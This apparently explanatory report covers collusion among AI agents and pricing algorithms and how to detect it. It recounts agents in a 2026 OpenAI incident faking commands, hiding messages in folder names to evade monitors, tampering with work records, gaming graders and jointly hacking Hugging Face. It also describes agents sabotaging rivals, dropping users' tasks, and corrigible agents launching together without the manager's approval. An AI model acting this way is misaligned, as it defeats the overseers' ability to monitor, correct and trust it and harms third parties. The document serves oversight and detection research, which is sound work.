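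The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's agents, some of which tried to defeat the company's checks. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their work. Agents developed a way to appear to run one command while running another, and shared it on a message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained such faked commands.

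The agents coordinated against their operator's oversight, but for a narrow purpose. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never people, and the faked commands were small tests. The agents broke OpenAI's rules to do well on a test OpenAI had set, which is different from pursuing an aim of their own. Some agents also resisted the group, and OpenAI reports that a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

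Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects groups of rogue agents to become more ambitious. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it is more likely to get stuck alone and look for help. As agents become more capable, they will rarely need help with modest goals, so the groups that still form will tend to have ambitious ones. Anderson accepts that the OpenAI incident is mixed evidence for this, because the group never moved beyond trying to pass its test. The argument also assumes that some agents will have ambitious goals of their own, which is much of what sceptics doubt.

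### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Someone who takes the market cases seriously can accept all of this and still argue that AI safety faces a similar problem, whoever benefits. A regulator who inspects Ana's program finds an instruction to maximise profit and nothing about Ben, and Ben's program looks just as harmless. The $30 price appears only when the two programs run against each other, so inspecting each program alone misses it. Most safety tests of AI models also examine one agent at a time.

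Anderson argues more generally that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members and may have dangerous abilities that none of them has. One example is the hacking group GTG-1002's espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude split the campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which they gave to other Claude agents, so each agent's work could pass inspection even though the whole campaign could not. Anderson adds that a developer can't predict from tests of a single agent how a large group would evolve. The only exceptions to single-agent testing that Anderson found in the safety reports companies publish with their models were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of group capabilities for Claude Opus 5.

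Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove a version of this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let humans oversee it and switch it off. In their example, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns. A different agent controls each campaign, and a human manager oversees both. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, scrap it, or wait for the manager to decide. If both campaigns run, they split one budget 40/60.

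The agents are uncertain what the campaigns are worth. Each expects its own to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. The manager knows the true values but sometimes picks the worse option. The agent with the smaller share of the budget expects these payoffs:

| What the agent does | If the other campaign is scrapped | If the other agent launches |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | 0.48 | −0.10 |
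| Waits for the manager | 0.49 | −0.18 |
| Scraps its campaign | 0 | −0.48 |

Without the other campaign, the agent does best by waiting, so it would appear corrigible if tested alone. If the other agent launches, waiting becomes riskier, because the manager might run only the other campaign, and this agent expects that campaign to lose money. Launching guarantees its own campaign part of the budget. The other agent reasons the same way, so both launch without waiting for the manager to decide.

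The result holds for a range of values, so the example is less contrived than it looks from a lone agent's preference for waiting, which is only 0.01 here. The paper's formulas show that launching together is stable whenever each agent values its own campaign at between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other's at the negative of that amount. Throughout that range, each agent would wait if alone.

The result proves that corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group, but it doesn't establish how often they will. If the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values, agents that would wait when acting alone also wait when acting together. The kettle shops don't meet this condition, because what Ana earns from a price depends on what Ben charges. The failure also requires a manager who makes mistakes, since an agent loses nothing by deferring to a perfect one. Finally, the agents in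 the model choose at the same moment and can't communicate.

In an experiment with language models, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect. Their paper, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents running on the same model. The teams and single agents wrote business advice, such as how a regional bank could increase its profits, for ten scenarios based on US enforcement actions. With Claude Opus 4.1, human raters who did not know which advice came from teams gave the teams' advice an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' advice. The teams' advice scored higher for business value.

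Dividing up the work seems to have caused much of the difference. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, tended to ignore the ethical side, while single agents saw the whole problem. When a team member raised concerns, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. Single agents also refused more requests outright, but this accounted for only about 22% of the difference.

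With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the business scenarios and in a programming task about treating hospital patients. It remained in a task about recommending news articles, where misinformation attracted more readers. The two OpenAI models tested showed no general gap, but one scored low on ethics even when working alone, and the other struggled with the team format.

Even the least ethical teams were trying to help their clients. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a group can behave worse than its members, but like the market cases, it doesn't show agents turning on their operators. The argument about groups establishes that tests of single agents could miss such behaviour, but not that it will happen.

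These sources are also less independent than they look. Hammond, who co-wrote the corrigibility proof, works at the same foundation as Anderson and led the earlier report on multi-agent risks. These ties matter less for the proof, because readers can check the mathematics, and for the experiment, because Shen and colleagues work mainly at Anthropic.

### Does coordination grow with capability?

If coordination depended on agents' skill, each new generation of models should coordinate more than the last. Anthropic tested this by giving groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build an online fantasy game in a shared codebase. Agents proposed changes, which the group could merge into the common version.

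In groups of 80, the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly by keeping to their own files, which prevented conflicts but involved little teamwork. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes. Every group produced a bad game, and it made little difference whether Anthropic assigned the agents to teams or put one of them in charge.

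In another experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that everyone knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. Mythos 5's skill at this task could help colluding agents pool what they know, or help one dissenting agent persuade the rest to stop.

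Anthropic also studied what agents do when their instructions conflict. It assigned three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised malicious code as a rival's.

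Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. But some Mythos 5 runs reached a truce only after one agent had won by force and then reversed its win, so the newer model wasn't simply more peaceful.

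In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents decided among themselves which user would get what they had asked for. They held a contest between the three versions of the program, and the losers gave up their users' tasks. In one run, an agent looked for contest rules that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The contests were better than four hours of sabotage, and nobody could have satisfied all three users. Still, these runs come closer than any of the other experiments to showing agents jointly setting aside their operators' instructions, and they depended on a model that was good at reaching agreements.

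More capable models may also be better at covert communication. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and others in which one model had to pass a hidden message to another while an overseer watched. GPT-2 could not do it, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time. These models are now old. The researchers had also asked for the hidden messages, so the result shows what the models were able to do, not whether they were inclined to do it.

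Anthropic concludes that coordination does not emerge naturally from greater intelligence, or from making each agent safe on its own. Its results suggest that newer models are generally, though unevenly, better at reaching agreements. Successive models also differ in their training, so the improvement may not come from capability alone. Agents that are better at reaching agreements could form more cartels as well as more truces.

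### How far should the markets change an estimate?

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that capable agents will coordinate against their operators on a serious scale within a few years. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Out of 100 possible futures, this person expects such coordination in 20 and not in the other 80.

Suppose evidence like the market cases would turn up in 60% of the 20 futures with the coordination and 40% of the 80 without it. Its likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. The evidence would turn up in 12 futures with the coordination and 32 without it, so seeing it raises the estimate from 20% to 12 out of 44, or 27%. Evidence that would turn up in 30% of the 20 futures but only 5% of the 80 has a ratio of 6. It would turn up in 6 futures with the coordination and 4 without it, so seeing it raises the estimate from 20% to 60%.

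For this hypothesis, the ratio for the market cases should probably be no higher than 1.5, because software that makes money for its operators would spread in either kind of future. The ratio should be higher for an incident in which agents secretly communicate and try to defeat their operator's checks. For the OpenAI incident, it should be lower than for similar behavior in ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards and many of the tasks were impossible.

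Applying the ratio once for each market would be a mistake because the three markets overlap. Coordination through a shared third party is the most likely explanation in two of them and a possible one in the third. Someone who has already learned that a common vendor can align its clients' prices learns less from seeing a common agency align its clients' bids. If the three observations were independent, each with a ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio would be about 3.4, enough to raise the estimate from 20% to 46%.

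All three studies could also be wrong in the same direction. In each market, researchers had to estimate how independent firms would have behaved, and their methods may tend to understate the margins that competing firms earn.

Researchers also study the markets where they can get data. Petrol prices in Germany are public, and the search engine supplied data only on auctions in which a shared agency made coordination possible. Another study that Hammond and colleagues cite as evidence of algorithmic collusion covers sellers who compete to have their offer shown most prominently on a large online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands. Those sellers can also see each other's prices.

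Visible prices make a market easier to study, but they also make tacit collusion easier. Suppose 100 markets use pricing software and 20 of them publish their prices. If firms coordinate in 10 of those 20 markets but in only 8 of the other 80, researchers who study the visible markets will find coordination in half of them, while the true share across all 100 is 18%. With AI agents, researchers could instead underestimate coordination, because they can't use price data to detect agents that coordinate through a hidden channel.

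*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* gives further reasons to doubt that the evidence transfers to more capable agents. Researchers still dispute how serious the threat is outside fuel retail. Most simulations use Q-learning, although there is little evidence that firms commonly use it to set prices. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to a different market. No general theory predicts when learning programs will reach competitive prices, high prices or endless cycles.

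These are good reasons not to assume that real markets will behave like simulations. They are weaker objections to the worry about language-model agents, which can reach high prices without long training in a market. But the evidence for this comes from experiments with the agents themselves, so it doesn't strengthen the evidence from fuel, rents or ads.

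## Which tests can tell coordination from independent behaviour?

No test can tell coordination from independent behaviour using prices alone. The better tests also use sellers' costs, records of who bought which software, or the pricing program itself. AI agents are easier to test in one respect, because a researcher can run the same agents again without letting them observe each other.

### Prices that move together, or not at all

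A price screen searches market data for patterns that competition should rarely produce, such as prices that move in parallel or stay unusually stable. It needs only prices, so an authority can run it on hundreds of markets.

Suppose the factory charges $20, $24, $21 and $26 for a kettle over four weeks. If Ana and Ben compete, each charges $2 more than the factory, so their prices are $22, $26, $23 and $28. A screen for parallel price movements flags them, although they are only passing on the same costs. If they collude at $30, neither price moves, and the same screen misses the collusion. A screen for stable prices would catch it, but would also flag two competing shops whose factory never changed its price.

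An analyst who knows the costs can subtract them and examine the rest. But independent sellers can have more in common than any analyst can measure. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, studied 24 days of auctions in which firms bid to assemble the next batch of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. After removing everything that public data could explain, they measured the remaining correlation between each pair of bidders, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. To wrongly flag only 5% of the pairs with no known connection, a screen would have to ignore correlations below 0.81. Excluding pairs that submitted their bids at the same time lowered this threshold to 0.50.

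More data did not help. When Xu and colleagues used thirty times as many auctions for the same pairs of bidders, the correlation that chance could produce fell from 0.15 to 0.03, but the level a screen would have to ignore fell only from 0.91 to 0.89 (before they removed any connected pairs). Some of the most closely matched bidders turned out to be one firm using several names, which is legal. Some of the remaining pairs may have been colluding, in which case the true threshold is lower.

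Screens that examine one seller at a time can also miss coordination, however much data an authority has. Xu and colleagues prove that each bidder's record can look competitive while the bids depend on each other in a way that costs the auctioneer money.

### Do prices rise as more firms adopt?

In *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, Harrington (2024) proposes a test for markets where competitors buy pricing software from the same vendor. If the firms agreed to adopt the software, the average price that adopters charge should rise with the share of firms that adopt. If each firm decided independently, the average should stay the same as that share changes.

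Harrington's formulas give the following average prices for a product that costs $10 to make, using the values from the paper's own charts:

| Share of firms that adopt | Adopters' price if they decided independently | Adopters' price if they agreed | Other firms' price if the adopters agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $88 | $97 | $89 |
| 50% | $88 | $113 | $94 |
| 75% | $88 | $142 | $105 |

The vendor keeps the average price at $88 and earns its fee by helping clients respond to changes in demand. Raising the average would make the software less attractive, because a firm that decides alone compares subscribing with staying out while others subscribe. For example, if half the firms subscribe and the program charges $113, a subscriber earns about $6,600 at average demand, while a firm that stays out and charges $94 earns about $7,000.

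If the firms agree that either all or none of them will subscribe, each firm's alternative to subscribing is a market where nobody has the software. It would earn only about $6,100 in that market, so a program that charges $113 is worth paying for.

The test requires a list of adopters, their prices, and markets or periods with different adoption rates. It can miss an agreement if firms with high costs adopt first, because adopters' average price may then fall as firms with lower costs join. It can also wrongly indicate an agreement if the data cover only a boom. Even without an agreement, the program responds more strongly to demand as more firms adopt, so adopters' prices during a boom rise with adoption.

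Harrington treats the German petrol study, in which margins rose most where every station had adopted pricing software, as a proof of concept. But the test assumes that the stations shared a vendor, and we don't know whether they did. Separate programs that had learned to collude could produce the same pattern without any agreement. US rents also rose with adoption, but the program may have estimated incorrectly how tenants respond to rent, an error that the vendor in Harrington's model never makes.

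Harrington disclosed that a defendant in litigation over hotel-pricing software hired him after the study began. No client funded or reviewed the work.

### Could the seller have earned more?

A regret audit tests whether a seller could have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, given what its rivals charged. Jason Hartline and colleagues first proposed it in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024). *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) extended it to more kinds of pricing program.

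The audit measures calibrated regret, also called swap regret. For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement price that would have added the most profit in the rounds when the seller charged that price. The auditor then adds up these gains and divides by the total number of rounds.

Suppose kettles cost $20 and Ben charges $30 a kettle each day for 100 days. Ana charges $30 on 60 of those days and $28 on the other 40.

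- On a $30 day, Ana sells ten kettles and makes $100. A price of $29 would have sold all twenty and made $180, which is $80 more.
- On a $28 day, Ana sells twenty kettles and makes $160. A price of $29 would have made $20 more.

Ana's regret is (60 × 80 + 40 × 20)/100, or $56 a day. If both shops had charged the competitive $22 throughout, no replacement would have earned more, and Ana's regret would have been zero.

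The calculation keeps Ben's prices fixed, so it leaves out any price war that a cut to $29 might start. A seller that doesn't undercut because it fears a price war therefore has high regret, and so does a program that never learned that undercutting is profitable. The audit can detect both genuine and spurious collusion, but it can't tell them apart.

An auditor can't see how many kettles Ana would have sold at $29, but can estimate it if her pricing program chooses prices partly at random, as many do. The auditor needs a log of each price, the resulting sales, and the probability with which the program chose that price. The 2024 version of the test required programs to have some chance of choosing each possible price in every round. The 2025 version drops this requirement and instead has the auditor assume whatever is least favourable to the seller about any price the program never tried.

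The auditor doesn't know the seller's cost either, so it uses whichever plausible cost gives the lowest regret. With enough data, a seller will very probably pass if its regret is below a chosen threshold, and fail if its regret is more than twice that threshold even at the most favourable cost.

Passing the audit means the seller's record is consistent with competing at some plausible cost. A seller that fails has not shown it was competing, perhaps because it colluded, priced badly or kept too few records. Hartline and colleagues would make failing the audit a violation in itself, arguing that good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain. Hartline's January 2026 review, *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, keeps the same definition of competitive behaviour and acknowledges that the audit would also fail a seller that posts high prices out of ignorance.

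An auditor who is unsure of a seller's costs can miss collusion. If Ana and Ben both charge $30 every day, Ana's regret is $80 a day if her cost is $20, but zero if it is $28. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated two Q-learning programs. The programs settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable competitive outcome of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was 0.012, well above an example threshold of 0.006. Assuming a cost of 0.3, its estimated regret was only 0.003, so the seller would pass if the auditor considered that cost plausible.

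The audit may also need a lot of data. For a program that has ten possible prices and gives each price it uses at least a 5% chance, the formula in the 2025 paper requires about 290 million rounds, assuming a threshold of 5% of the highest price and 95% confidence. At the pace of German petrol stations, that many price changes would take more than 40,000 years. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and the simulation used only a million rounds, but Hartline and colleagues accept that the method suits fast online markets best.

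### Questioning the program directly

An authority that can obtain a pricing program can feed it invented situations and see how it responds. The forced-deviation test does this by making one program cut its price. Harrington suggests a version for shared software, in which the auditor varies demand and the share of firms that use it.

In the example above, suppose demand is a fifth below average and adoption rises from 25% to 75%. A program designed for independent clients would lower its price from about $76 to $65, because it responds more strongly to weak demand. One designed for a group with an agreement would raise its price from about $85 to $119. A program is therefore suspicious if it charges more at nearly every level of demand as adoption grows. The auditor doesn't need sales data for this test, but must be able to change the adoption rate in the program or obtain older versions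 of it.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose a test for coordination between separate pricing programs. The auditor stops the programs from learning and maps which prices they would set after each possible pair of prices. One warning sign is that many pairs lead directly to the same pair, as they might if the programs punished a price cut and then returned to a high price. In simulations with Q-learning, such features of the map were strongly correlated with high profits.

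A map can mislead in the same way as the forced-deviation test, because prices can return to their old level even when the programs' tables hold random numbers. A map showing that prices return to one outcome is therefore weak evidence of punishment unless the auditor also checks that undercutting would be unprofitable.

### Forty real cases and 95 false alarms

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when coordination is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 markets are coordinated, and a test catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will flag 40 coordinated markets and 95 others, so only about 30% of its alarms will be correct.

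The test is still informative. It flags 80% of coordinated markets and 10% of independent ones, a likelihood ratio of 8, so a flag raises the chance of coordination from 5% to 30%. That may be enough to justify asking a firm for its records, but not to fine it. A market that the test doesn't flag has only about a 1% chance of being coordinated.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching every case. If the test caught all 50 coordinated markets but still flagged 95 competitive ones, 34% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught only 40 but wrongly flagged 1% of competitive markets instead of 10%, about 80% of its alarms would be correct.

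A second test could achieve much the same. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, it would flag 32 of the 40 real cases again but only nine or ten of the 95 competitive markets. But if a shared cost shock caused false positives in both tests, the second might flag all 95 again. An authority should therefore follow a price screen with a test that uses different information, such as adoption records.

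Authorities seldom know what share of markets are coordinated or how often a test is wrong. The study of ad agencies could not measure its false-alarm rate directly, and the conduct test used on US rents has a known error rate only if its model of renters and landlords is accurate.

### Running the same agents apart

With AI agents, researchers can often observe the competitive benchmark instead of estimating it. They can run the same agents on the same tasks, with the same instructions and budgets, but block every way for the agents to observe or contact each other. Suppose agents break into an outside server in 30 of 100 ordinary runs. If they also break in during 28 of 100 separated runs, contact made little difference and the agents were mostly acting alike. If they break in during only two of the separated runs, contact probably caused most of the break-ins.

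The separated runs need to use the same models and settings, because copies of a model behave alike even without contact. Xu and colleagues had 20 language models bid in simulated auctions. After accounting for everything the agents could see, two agents on the same model still had a correlation of 0.053, while agents on different models had almost none. The correlation disappeared when the researchers made the models' outputs more random. A researcher who compared copies of one model with a mixture of models could therefore mistake this similarity for coordination.

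*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2026) used a comparison of this kind to look for collusion within teams. The agents worked together on simulated tasks, such as scheduling meetings or transferring hospital patients, and were supposed to maximise the whole team's reward. In some runs, two agents also had a private channel but were not told to collude. The researchers measured how much more reward each agent could have obtained by changing only its own choice. The pair had an advantage if it had missed out on less reward than its teammates.

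The private channel increased the pair's advantage for 11 of 19 models. That count alone is very weak evidence for Nakamura and colleagues' conclusion that most models have a propensity to collude, because 19 coin tosses would give 11 or more heads about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, its advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models. Coin tosses would give a count at least that high only about 1% of the time, so the method can detect deliberate collusion, at least across many models.

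Nakamura and colleagues also had a language model read the agents' messages and score them for collusion from 0 to 5. The score rose by a point or more for 15 models with the instruction to favour the pair, and for only two without it. But across models, the scores had only a weak, slightly negative relationship with the advantage the pair gained. Some agents planned to collude and then didn't, so a test should check what agents do as well as what they write.

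The control runs had a single public channel, so adding a private channel gave the pair both secrecy and an extra way to communicate. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects. A better control would give the pair an extra channel that everyone could read. The researchers also knew which agents might collude, whereas an investigator would usually have to search for them.

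Not every comparison between groups of agents provides this benchmark. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which two language-model agents chose how much of each product to sell. They found severe collusion in 50% of runs without any rules, and in 5.6% when an outside system enforced penalties. But the experiment varied the rules rather than whether the agents could observe each other, so it doesn't show how often isolated agents would have divided up the market anyway.

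Separating agents is also difficult in a market. Even if Ana's agent can't see Ben's price, it can notice that its own sales have fallen. And separation does not remove coordination that needs no contact. If two copies both charge $30 because each expects the other to reason the same way, they may do the same when separated, and their behaviour will then look independent in the test. To detect this, a researcher would have to vary what the agents believe about each other, for example by telling some that their competitor is a simple program.

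Agents may also behave differently if they realise they are being tested. Nakamura and colleagues tried to make their tasks realistic, but did not measure whether the agents noticed the test.

### When there is nothing to compare with

If nobody can rerun the agents, an investigator can sometimes build a rough benchmark from their records. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied groups of ten agents that each guessed a number, trying to make the total match a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. One of the paper's tests shifts the agents' records in time relative to each other, so that each agent keeps its own pattern of behaviour but its choices no longer line up with the others'. If the link between agents is stronger in the original records than in the shifted ones, something connected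 their behaviour.

The link between Ana's and Ben's prices might come from a shared input. Shifting Ana's prices by three weeks breaks their link to Ben's prices, but it also breaks their link to the factory's price rise, which both shops responded to. Riedl therefore added other checks, including baselines without coordination. The agents divided the work in a way that helped the group only when they had individual personas and were told to think about what the others might do.

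No benchmark exists yet for the attack on Hugging Face. To find out how many agents would have attacked without the message board, investigators would have to run the same models on the same tasks with the board blocked. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations.

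Comparing how agents act together and apart is even harder when they come from several companies and interact on the open internet. No single company can rerun all of them, and the websites and people they dealt with will have changed. Any remaining messages may prove that the agents communicated, but not how each would have acted on its own.

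## Which signs would come early enough to be worth tracking?

For AI agents, the signs most worth tracking are serious unauthorised messages during training and the share of agents that join a rule-breaking group in a staged test. Both could give weeks of warning, but only the developer can measure them in an unreleased model. For pricing software, the most informative sign is a rise in margins in markets where every competitor uses the software, but customers are already paying more by the time it appears.

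A sign is worth tracking if it does well on five questions:

1. How long before the harm does it appear?
2. How much more likely is it if the danger is real than if it isn't?
3. Who can measure it?
4. Does it stay reliable once someone has a reason to change it?
5. What would anyone do on seeing it?

The earliest signs are often the least informative. According to OpenAI, the first known trace of trouble was a file that an agent wrote to a shared software service on 20 April 2026, 90 days before the company began stopping its tests. But agents often write such files for harmless reasons such as storing notes, so this one was weak evidence of trouble. The note of 12 May, in which an agent asked other agents for a missing file, was harder to explain as harmless. The danger was obvious when agents took control of a research cluster on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already been hacked by then.

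### Unauthorised messages in training

Whether a developer notices a warning sign depends on what it counts. In the training run where OpenAI found a rise in serious unauthorised communication, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, so anyone tracking only the overall rate would have missed the rise.

The first note came 60 days before the break-in at Hugging Face, so this sign comes early, but it is less clear how informative it is. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally improvised channels during the training of several models, so the behaviour doesn't always lead to an incident. To estimate a likelihood ratio, researchers would need to know how often serious messages appear in training runs that caused trouble and in runs that didn't.

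Only the developer has these records, and the measure can easily become unreliable. After OpenAI erased the first message board, agents built another by writing messages in folder names instead of files. A monitor that searched only files would have found nothing. Anderson warns that using an AI grader to penalise bad behaviour won't solve the problem while that behaviour still earns a high reward, because training will push models to do it more subtly.

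OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. If detected messages become rarer, the training may have worked, or the agents may have found a channel that the monitor misses. A developer can partly distinguish between these explanations by keeping some monitors out of training. It can also plant decoys, such as a fake password that no legitimate task requires, and count how often agents use them. OpenAI plans to add tripwires based on deception, which probably means decoys of this kind.

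If an agent asks for help, staff should find and close the channel it used. If agents are sharing passwords or ways to break into systems, staff should stop the run.

### How many agents join in

Wijk and colleagues found that only about 20% of the agents active on OpenAI's message board joined the attack before an agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. At the height of the attack, the share was over 90%. Participation therefore depended heavily on whether the attack seemed to be working, and it became high only once the attack was under way.

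A developer could look for earlier signs by staging the situation: putting a message board where supposedly isolated agents might find it, filling it with a fixed set of posts from a group that is breaking the rules, and counting how many agents find the board and how many then join. A control group should get the same opportunity to cheat with no sign of other agents, because copies of a model facing the same problem might cheat anyway.

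Both counts matter, because halving either the share of agents that find the board or the share of those that join halves the group. If 6% of 20,000 agents find the board and 58% of those join, the group has about 700 members, roughly the number that attacked Hugging Face. The test should also let agents work for as long as they would in the developer's largest experiments, because OpenAI found that agents that did more reasoning were more likely to end up on the board.

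A developer could run this test before launching thousands of copies of a new model, and outsiders could run it on released models. If most agents joined, the developer could keep the model away from shared services until it had fixed the problem. The main weakness is that agents may behave well because they recognise the test. Developers would have to change the setting regularly and avoid training on it, or a model might score well only because it had learned this particular test.

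### Giving up a task for the group

Anderson thinks it is important to know how readily agents will abandon their own task for one a group assigns, because agents that defer to a group are easier to draw into large-scale collusion. Abandoning a task could be a more informative sign than joining a group, since an agent may join simply because it expects to benefit.

On OpenAI's message board, most volunteers had little to lose. The agents described by Wijk and colleagues were more hesitant when they had something at stake. One came up with a script that would send the others information about the grader after its own run had ended. Shortly before submitting its work, it deleted its own version because it judged the risk too high for the benefit. Another agent promised to shut down the program it needed for its task, then tried to delay for two hours, and apparently gave in when a third agent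 pressed it to keep its word.

A useful test would therefore measure how much an agent will give up at another agent's request. Researchers could give agents tasks with different chances of success and have another agent ask them to quit. Quitting a task with a 5% chance of success shows little, but quitting one with an 80% chance would be worrying. The agent making the request must have no authority over the others, because a model trained for teamwork should drop a task when its legitimate coordinator tells it to.

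Agents began taking such risks for the group on July 9, two days before the break-in. Two days is very little time for staff who read transcripts by hand, but plenty for an automatic monitor that can stop a run.

### The same pricing game for every model

Published pricing experiments can't show whether new models collude more than old ones, because the experiments use different markets and instructions. Garra found that the wording of the instructions alone can make a large difference. Anthropic compared several generations of its models on other coordination tasks, but didn't break down its pricing game results by model.

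A fixed game would keep the number of sellers, the instructions and the length of play the same for every model. It should have one version with a private channel and one without. It should also measure profit, because some agents set prices so high that they earn less than they would by competing. Each model needs enough runs, because if one model colludes in 30% of runs and its successor in 50%, the difference could easily be chance with 20 runs each but probably wouldn't be with 100.

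Anyone with access to a released model can run the game without the developer's cooperation. But a model's training data may describe the standard market, including its competitive price of $1.47, and the model could learn to charge that price when it recognises the market. The tester should therefore vary the costs and demand and keep some versions secret.

A rise in collusion would be a good reason to test a model further before firms let it set prices, but only weak evidence that the model will work against its operator.

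### Relying on one vendor, or on the machine

Concentration among pricing vendors can be visible long before any harm occurs. Suppose 30% of shops use one vendor and neighbouring shops choose independently. Both shops will then use that vendor in 9% of neighbouring pairs. If the vendor's share doubles to 60%, that rises to 36%, so the opportunity for hub-and-spoke coordination grows faster than the vendor's sales.

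A vendor can dominate a market just because its software is good, so concentration has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Lee's experiments also showed that a mixture of vendors isn't necessarily safe. Concentration is more useful for judging how far a failure would spread. Anderson argues that when one copy of a model misbehaves in a particular situation, other copies are likely to do the same, so many agents working in the same codebase could misbehave at once.

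For the same reason, Anderson recommends that monitors use a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them about an attack that its own copies took part in, but they could not rule it out.

AI companies and pricing vendors know who their own customers are, but usually not which customers' agents deal with one another. The census of petrol-pricing software that Clark and Ershov propose would provide this information for one market. High concentration alone wouldn't justify accusing anyone, but a competition authority could use it to decide where to start collecting data on prices and costs.

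The share of recommendations that people accept without review is also limited as a sign of coordination. It shows whether the operator is watching, but managers would also accept good advice from an algorithm that sets prices independently. If the law required a minimum level of human review, the figure could become worthless, because a manager can click "reviewed" without reading anything.

With AI agents, another model may do the reviewing. OpenAI recommends a mode for its coding tool in which a second model checks actions that need special permission. In early tests on runs from the Hugging Face incident, the second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. A low rate of human review doesn't always mean that actions go unchecked, so a better measure would count the risky actions that neither a person nor an independent monitor checked.

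### Margins where every rival has adopted

Margins are harder to manipulate than most of these signs because high margins are the harm itself. They are more informative when they rise only where all local competitors use pricing software, as they did in Germany, although automatic price matching could produce the same pattern.

If German petrol stations had to report their pricing software as well as their prices, the Bundeskartellamt could compare margins every month and might notice a rise within months. Coordination in rental markets and ad auctions would still take longer to detect, because outsiders can't see landlords' costs or the value of a click to an advertiser.

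If margins rise, an authority should ask the vendor for the pricing algorithm's code and test it. Fining firms for higher margins alone would punish some that had only become better at pricing.

### Signs that add little

The number of agents in use will grow whether or not they coordinate, because firms find them useful. That number affects how large a failure could be, but it hardly changes the chance that agents are inclined to coordinate.

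A single demonstration can prove that something is possible, which is valuable the first time, but it is poor evidence of how often that thing happens. Suppose researchers try 20 set-ups, each with a 5% chance of producing something that looks like a cartel by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one will, and people will hear about that one. A rate from repeated runs, including those that show no collusion, is much more useful.

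Agents' talk of solidarity is an unreliable sign of coordination. On OpenAI's board, agents called themselves a "swarm" and greeted each other with great excitement, but nearly all those that joined the attack in its busiest hour also gave a reason connected to their own test. In the *COLOSSEUM* experiments, what agents wrote about colluding had little connection with how much the colluding pair gained. Agents that coordinate through prices alone may never write about solidarity. A message that assigns work or shares a password is better evidence of coordination than one that praises the group.

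### Would these signs have appeared in time?

The table shows when each sign would have appeared if someone had been measuring it. The 2026 dates refer to the OpenAI incident.

| Sign | German fuel | US rents | Search ads | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious unauthorised messages in training | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | From 12 May, 60 days before the break-in |
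| Share of agents that join the group | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | High only on 11 July, during the attack, but a staged test might have shown it earlier |
| Giving up a task for the group | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | From 9 July, two days before the break-in |
| Fixed pricing game | Perhaps in 2017, if someone had tested the software before its release | Perhaps, if someone had tested one program with several landlords | Unlikely, because an agency can choose to coordinate its clients | Unlikely, because the game doesn't involve hacking |
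| Concentration on one vendor or model | Unknown, because client lists are private | By December 2017, when RealPage bought its main competitor | By January 2017, when many keywords had several clients of one agency network | From the start, but one model is normal in a company's own tests |
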